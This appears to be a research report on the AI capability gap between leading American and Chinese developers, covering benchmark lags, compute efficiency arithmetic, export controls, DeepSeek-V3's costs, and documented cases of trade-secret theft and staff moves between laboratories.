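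By late 2026 the hidden lead may have grown. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubted these models could be released safely. The report relies on insiders' accounts, and outsiders cannot convert "far more powerful" into a lead in months. If leaders hold back their best models while followers keep publishing theirs, the measured lag will shrink even if the real lag doesn't. scaling01 suspected that this explained part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up in July.

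Raschka notes that followers may also have private models. Moonshot and DeepSeek have less reason to delay releases, since they gain attention by releasing quickly, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they are holding models back.

### Has the gap changed since January 2025?

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the usual starting point for claims that China has caught up. The next table applies Raschka's method to ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Each model listed was the highest-scoring Chinese model when it came out.

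| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Points behind the frontier | Days since a leader first scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 153 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 159 |
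| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 133 |

R1's 34-day lag is the least reliable entry. On these scores, R1 beat OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, and only the full o1, released that December, was better. But the margins of error for R1 and o1-mini, one of the September models, overlap. If the two are counted as equal, R1 was 130 days behind, the same as on Raschka's index. In Epoch AI's earlier comparison of the two countries, which used scores from December 2025, the gap is never less than four months.

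The falling lag in days in the last four rows and what has happened since give some support to the view that the gap is closing. On the Progress Index, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag AISI measured in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since 2022 into three eras and find that open-weight models matched the first leading model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. The time fell from 8.5 months for o1-preview to 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. But three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on which model begins each one. For example, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests and took six months to match. The leaders have also released several better models by the time a follower matches the first model of an era.

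The case for a widening gap relies on private tests and on the gap measured in points. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap on both public and private tests was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The two sets of tests do not overlap, which makes a fluke less likely. On the ECI, the best Chinese model was three points behind in January 2025 and eight behind in May 2026.

The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four adds little to that case because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier one had a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, covered nearly three years while the later one covered five months, and used a different kind of average.

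Much of the disagreement arises because the 17-benchmark analysis appeared before Kimi K3, and the strongest evidence for narrowing comes from that model and its successor. The gap appears to have widened during 2025 and narrowed again in 2026. By the second half of 2026, it was back to between two and five months on broad indexes, close to its size when R1 came out.

The gap between leaders and followers has not closed. CAISI found that the best Chinese model trailed the leading American ones in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and again in April and June 2026. In October Epoch AI still put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, longer than AISI had found in the summer on different tests. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether followers could match the large jumps in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made.

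## How far compute and efficiency explain the catch-up

A follower that waits for better training methods can match today's leader with fewer chips. It doesn't need anyone's secrets if those methods are public or it finds them itself. How much of the measured lag this explains is relevant to Bostrom's expectation that, once methods are public, developers' ranking depends mostly on who can pay for computation.

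### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls. If efficiency triples each year and a model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, training a model of the same capability will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 10^25 in two.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate at about sixfold a year. They scored 179 models on the scale that underlies the ECI and assumed that

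C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from models that differed in compute but used the same methods, four each from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. The average k was 0.168, which was then used to calculate b for any model with known compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

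The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The first LLaMA family alone implies a fivefold improvement a year, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They got ninefold when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

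The central estimate is that better methods account for slightly more than half of recent progress. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale used, and about 0.3 units of that would have come without extra compute.

Older estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 figure of about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the new pretraining methods of 2026 gave about a threefold gain.

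Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Pretraining loss measures a model's errors in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did in 2022–2025. But OpenAI's capability scores have not risen correspondingly faster, and nobody has established why.

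All the yearly rates also depend on the assumption that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many methods help more as training runs grow. In his invented example, a method saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A follower with fewer chips would then gain less than the leader from the same method. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but lacked the data to test for it.

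### Anthropic's disclosure

Leading companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic made an exception in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. He credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

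Some of the gains came after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 scores 6.6 ECI points higher than V3 after cheap reasoning training.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, at least some good methods have not spread. But Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data, so the comparison is partly a guess.

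### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose that efficiency grows by a factor g each year, that every improvement reaches everyone at once, and that the follower's compute stays the same. If the leader used S times as much compute, the follower matches today's leader after

T = ln S / ln g years.

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, sixfold annual growth gives a lag of 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The same formula also gives the compute shortfall that would produce a given lag. The table shows this shortfall for lags of four months, Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models, and seven months, its estimate for Chinese models.

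| Efficiency growth per year | Months to catch up with a tenth of the compute | Shortfall implied by a 4-month lag | Shortfall implied by a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| 6× | 15 | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 9× | 13 | 2.1× | 3.6× |
| 20× | 9 | 2.7× | 5.7× |
| 50× | 7 | 3.7× | 9.8× |

A follower that is short of money but free to buy any chip catches up slightly sooner. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If efficiency also grows sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would catch up in 13 or 14 months instead of 15.

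The leader also keeps improving while followers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where every developer, including the leader, can achieve more with the compute it has.

For example, suppose a leader has 10^26 FLOP and a follower has 10^25. After a year in which efficiency grows sixfold, matching the leader's old model takes only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly within the follower's reach. But the leader can now build a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. It still has ten times the follower's compute, so its advantage in capability is unchanged in the formula used by Ho and colleagues. Faster progress in efficiency shortens the lag in months but doesn't bring the follower's best model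 any closer to the leader's.

Which effect matters more depends on what people worry about. If a certain level of hacking skill is dangerous, the access effect determines how soon many groups have it. In a contest where only the best model wins, the leader can keep winning even as everyone else improves.

### The real gap is larger

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven and American laboratories six to nine months ahead. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, these gaps in compute should produce a lag of 13 to 15 months. That is about twice Epoch AI's figure of seven months, even though the formula assumes that new methods spread instantly. If they took three months to spread, the predicted lag would be three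 months longer and even further from Epoch AI's figure.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that followers' compute grows too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both countries kept up that pace, a follower's gains from better methods and more chips would combine to a factor of 30 a year. A sevenfold shortfall would then mean a lag of about seven months, and a ninefold one about eight, which would almost eliminate the mismatch.

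Estimates for individual models do not fit this explanation very well, at least for 2025. The compute figures below come from Epoch AI, which calls its estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Date | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27 | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 133.1 |
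| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.7 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 146.1 |

The best Chinese models of January and November 2025 used almost the same amount of compute, yet the later one scored 6.4 ECI points higher. With Ho and colleagues' units converted to ECI points, that gain is equivalent to efficiency growing about sevenfold a year. So Chinese developers were improving their methods about as fast as the frontier as a whole, though some of the gain may have come from training on stronger models' answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also trained in 2025, may have been a much larger model, but it scored no higher than Kimi K2 Thinking.

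Comparing the two countries at a single date avoids guessing how fast compute grows. By the same conversion, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about nine ECI points, and a seven- to ninefold difference to eight or nine. The best Chinese model was three to eight points behind at the releases between January 2025 and July 2026. Chinese developers therefore matched, and often exceeded, the results expected from developers with equally good methods and that much less compute.

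Several things could explain why they did better:

- National totals may exaggerate the difference between training runs. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories.
- Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.
- Public tests may flatter the followers. On private tests the lag is eight to ten months, closer to what the arithmetic predicts.
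- The leaders may have used less compute than outsiders think, as Kaplan wrote of Anthropic.

Some leaders also used their compute inefficiently. xAI's Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute as R1 but scored slightly lower. This comparison exaggerates the difference in efficiency because R1 had extensive reinforcement learning, but it shows that a much larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model.

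The arithmetic cannot show where a follower's methods came from, because a stolen method saves as much compute as one from a published paper. But DeepSeek published many of its own methods, and a developer that can invent and explain new techniques has less need to steal them.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known example of a cheap follower after DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

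The compute figure is plausible. V3 used only 37 billion of its weights for each token, which cut the arithmetic of training to about an eighteenth of what using all of them would have taken. At six operations per active weight per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, and each would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second. That is a third of the H800's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and a smaller share of its top speed for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work.

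The dispute is mainly about what the $5.6 million leaves out. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips instead of renting them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. In Cottier's cost model for GPT-3, a project's total compute cost is two to five times that of its final run. The same multiplier would put V3's total compute cost between $11 million and $28 million.

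The low figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with the method already worked out. It is also fair to compare it with the cost of another model's final run, such as Cottier's $12 million estimate for GPT-3. It is a poor guide to what a new company would need to spend to develop a model like V3, because that company would also have to pay for experiments and experienced staff.

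V3 was a real but plausible advance in efficiency. It beat GPT-4 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, which requires efficiency to have grown at least 2.8-fold a year. That is less than half the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. V3 also outscored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet six months later, with an eighth of Claude's estimated compute. That implies growth of more than fiftyfold a year, so either the estimate for Claude is too high or V3 gained from something besides general progress in methods.

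### Did the chip controls preserve the lead?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and the US government restricted it a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, but relented that summer. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills that would further protect the American advantage, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act.

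Supporters of the controls think they have worked. In June 2026 David Feith argued that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind, "thanks in significant part" to the controls. In 2025 the leading Chinese training runs stayed nearly the same size and the gap in ECI points widened, which fits his view. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the controls.

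Limited capital would have held Chinese developers back even without the export controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their shortage of compute to both. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's yearly average. Chinese developers have got around the controls by smuggling chips and renting them in other countries.

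Other critics doubt that restrictions can keep the United States ahead for long. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that restrictions might buy time but recommends investing in talent, education and research. Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient, though V3 alone is not enough evidence of this, because every developer has reason to save compute.

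The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much the controls might delay the follower. Suppose they doubled the shortfall, from four and a half times to nine. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the follower's compute stays fixed, that adds 4.6 months to the lag. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, it adds only 2.4 months. Nobody knows whether the controls doubled the shortfall, but on these assumptions they added a few months to a lead the United States would have had anyway.

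Those months could become more valuable. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so its compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. If four companies split the American total equally, a ninefold national advantage would leave each with only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

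## What court cases and breaches show about theft and departing staff

Kokotajlo expected spying on AI projects to stay near its 2019 level, while Bostrom expected staff and interns who changed jobs to take ideas with them. Court files and press reports now give some evidence on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have been publicly confirmed since, as of December 2026. The thieves we know about took documents, source code and details of conversations.

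### The Google engineer

The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. So he took designs for the machines that train models, but no model weights. A rival short of chips would want such designs, but would still have to get the chips made.

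Ding wanted the designs for a business. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's supercomputing technology. Prosecutors argued that the documents let him skip much of the design work. His lawyer replied that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. His motive fits the prediction in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* that money would tempt more people than it had in the Manhattan Project.

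In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that the trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

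Chhabria had also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up running. The defence cited these findings when it asked for home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The court instead sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports. Ding is appealing.

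Stolen designs are sometimes useful to a follower. According to the US Department of Justice, Peter Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, consulted Broadcom's trade secrets while working for a Chinese start-up. He went to prison for eight months. Unlike Ding, who still had to build a company, Kim had joined one where he could use what he had taken.

Neither case shows that theft has become more common since 2019. Anthony Levandowski took thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 and later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

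### A hacked forum and a lawsuit over leavers

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites two people familiar with the incident who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore got know-how but no weights. The know-how may have been valuable, since OpenAI was about to release GPT-4, or had just released it, and was keeping the method secret. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and nobody has publicly linked the breach to a rival's model.

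xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed the main lawsuits about departing staff. Eight of its engineers and executives left in the summer of 2025, nearly all for OpenAI. xAI accused one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another of copying files to his own device, including a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans. A third former employee tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

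xAI sued Li and, separately, OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, because xAI had not alleged any facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the taking or that the former employees used stolen secrets there. xAI then filed a new complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI wanted the secrets of its Grok 4 model because it was behind in reinforcement learning, which is hard to believe of the company that had released the first reasoning model ten months before Grok 4. Lin dismissed this complaint for good in June. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, she reasoned, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Li denies wrongdoing.

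Lin ruled before OpenAI had to hand over internal records, so she did not decide whether any of xAI's code had reached OpenAI's systems. Li, at least, had little opportunity to bring it there, because xAI won a court order barring him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its material was deleted, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. The trade-secrets lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026) points out in *XAI V. OpenAI* that winning this order early weakened xAI's larger case, because Li never started work at OpenAI and so could not have used the code there.

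The last two incidents in the table are from 2026. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (*Closing the AI Security Gap*). In October, criminals twice stole data connected with Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others (Greig 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

| Incident | What got out | Known gain to a rival's model |
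|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips, networks and supercomputer software | None; the judge found he built no product |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Know-how from staff discussions | None |
| Departures from xAI, 2025 | Allegedly source code, files and work chats | None; Lin dismissed the claims against OpenAI |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of a tool, by accident | None |
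| Fireworks, October 2026 | Billing records, access credentials, datasets and other AI-related data | None |

"None" means only that no gain is public. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that a gain would be hard to prove because outsiders cannot trace what a model can do back to a particular file. A company notices a stolen customer list when a competitor starts calling its customers, but stolen training code leaves no such sign.

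Courts have sometimes inferred theft from speed. The self-driving car company WeRide sued a rival founded by its former chief executive. The rival had shown its driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so quickly. The court found this enough for a preliminary injunction. In AI, the same reasoning could easily lead a court to find theft where there was none. DeepSeek also took only ten weeks to follow o1-preview, but it used a method it had already published.

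### People who change jobs

The staff departure that did most to create a rival was legal. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. They included Tom Brown, the first-named author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, the first-named author of the paper on scaling laws. About three years later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4, and by December 2026 the company had the leading public model. Anthropic also needed billions of dollars from investors such as Amazon and Google, but Meta, which had far more money, matched GPT-4 four months after Anthropic did.

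In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up by hiring. Sam Altman said it was offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, joined Meta and became chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. A year and a half later Meta still had not overtaken OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Hiring may have kept it from falling further behind, but nobody can measure that.

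Staff also return to companies they have left. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, went back to OpenAI. Such moves spread methods around the industry without necessarily favouring the followers.

The *State of Talent Report* (2025) from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic also had the highest retention of the laboratories compared, with 80% of recruits still there after two years.

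Even that rate makes it hard to hoard ideas. If 80% stay for two years, about 11% leave each year. Suppose 20 people know a secret method, they decide independently whether to leave, and half of those who leave join a rival. The chance that at least one of them takes the method to a rival within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.053)^20 ≈ 0.66,

or about two in three. Leavers owe their old employer confidentiality and many will respect it, so the chance that the method itself spreads is lower. But it rises quickly with the number of people who know.

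Fewer people move between American and Chinese laboratories, though some who do are senior. Yonghui Wu left Google for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025. Shunyu Yao, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent in December 2025.

DeepSeek seems to have depended little on staff returning from abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, but students at universities there mostly learn what is already published.

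Most leading Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. The count gives each person equal weight, though, and one departing researcher who had run a frontier training project could matter more than fifty who had not.

### Why know-how moves with people

Engineers write documents for colleagues and leave out what those colleagues already know. A description of Google's supercomputer software is written for readers who have Google's chips, its other tools and coworkers they can ask. Ding had the documents and had worked at Google for years, but he still had only a plan to show investors.

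Experienced people also know what failed. Laboratories seldom publish their dead ends, although DeepSeek, for one, described giving up tree search. Someone who has watched an approach fail can quickly steer a new employer away from it. A logbook can record how Meta's engineers rescued the training of OPT-175B, but someone who has been through several such failures can recognise and deal with one that the logbook doesn't cover.

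In an example from Cottier's cost model for GPT-3, a less experienced team needs about four times as much chip time as a more experienced one to produce the same model.

This route also carries less legal risk, at least in California. In some other states, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Tishler explains that California courts reject this argument and don't treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation. An engineer who uploads a secret file to a private account risks prison. She can't lawfully disclose its contents from memory either, but it's very hard for anyone to separate what she remembers from her general skill.

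Nobody can memorize a model's weights, a dataset or a large body of source code, so a thief has to copy the files.

### How well the laboratories guard their secrets

After the forum breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, sent its board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, and denies that the memo was the reason. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that protecting secret training methods was more urgent than protecting model weights, because laboratories were already developing the methods that would lead to human-level AI. He expected the theft of weights to matter more later, once a stolen model could do AI research itself.

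RAND, a research institute, studied how to protect model weights in the same year and concluded that doing so properly would require large investments, starting at once. The study identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. For each method, the study estimates how feasible it would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. It also recommends giving fewer people access, which would protect against both insiders and outsiders who steal an insider's password.

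Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) extended the warning to data centres, which it considered vulnerable to Chinese sabotage as well as spying. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that states are trying to get American AI technology by recruiting insiders and placing people in remote jobs under false pretences.

These works make a good case that a determined state could steal a model, but they don't show that one has, and a list of possible attacks doesn't show how often anyone tries them. Their warnings are also mainly about models more powerful than those that existed when they were written. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands, which could be true even if those warnings are right.

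Followers have made progress without any known theft, which is a reason to doubt that theft was important to their catching up. Cottier saw no sign of espionage in the spread of GPT-3-like models, and DeepSeek's published methods and Zhipu's failed trial runs suggest that both companies solved problems for themselves.

### How much an empty record can tell us

Successful thefts can stay hidden, so the less often thefts become public, the weaker an empty record is as evidence that none happened. Suppose N thefts of weights have happened, and each independently had a chance q of becoming public by now. The chance that none has become public is (1 − q)^N.

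| Chance that a theft becomes public (q) | 1 theft | 3 thefts | 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

How many thefts could have happened without our hearing of any depends on q, the share that become public. If q is one in 20, there could have been ten thefts and we would probably have heard of none. If q is half, we would probably have heard of at least one even if there had been only three.

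The known cases suggest that q is low. OpenAI told its staff about the forum breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The story came out 15 months later only because insiders talked to reporters. Google locked Ding out of its network in late 2023, about a year and a half after he began copying files, when it learned he had pitched his start-up to investors in public. According to prosecutors, Ding had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China. A professional spy would have no reason to pitch in public, so the people who get caught are probably clumsier than those who do not. Their failure to build anything is weak evidence of what a state could do with the same files.

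The value of q may be higher for weights, because American companies have been quick to accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, and a stolen model would support their case in Washington far better than distillation does. But admitting such a theft would embarrass the victim much more than admitting that customers had broken its terms.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which makes some theft easier to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic can download those models and compare them with their own, so a rival that released a stolen copy would run a high risk of being caught. A careful thief would keep the stolen model private and use it to train another, with access to the hidden reasoning and word probabilities that paying customers normally don't get. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the new model from one trained on answers bought from the original.

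### What a stolen model is worth

Theft saves a follower at most the time it would have needed to catch up, minus the time it takes to get the copy working. A laboratory that took 23 months to match GPT-3, but could have had a stolen copy running in one month, would have gained 22 months. With the same one-month delay, a laboratory four to seven months behind in 2026 would gain three to six months. The copy then becomes outdated like any other model, and the thief has to steal again or build a successor. A company has to weigh the time gained against the risk of sanctions, which could cut off its access to chips and customers.

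This reasoning applies only to those who can rebuild. A criminal group or a poor country cannot train a frontier model, so its alternative to theft is to wait for an open-weight model of the same quality. That also takes months now, but those months may be all that matters to somebody who wants to break into computer systems before the defenders have fixed them.

Two developments could make theft more valuable again. If laboratories keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview, a thief who steals those models would gain more than the lag between public models suggests. And if AI takes over much of AI research, a stolen model would speed up the follower's research, and so would remain useful after the next model came out.

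It is also circular to argue that theft has little value because followers catch up quickly. They may be fast partly because they have stolen methods. It would help to compare how quickly followers catch up with leaders that guard their secrets well and with leaders that don't, but outsiders don't know which companies do.
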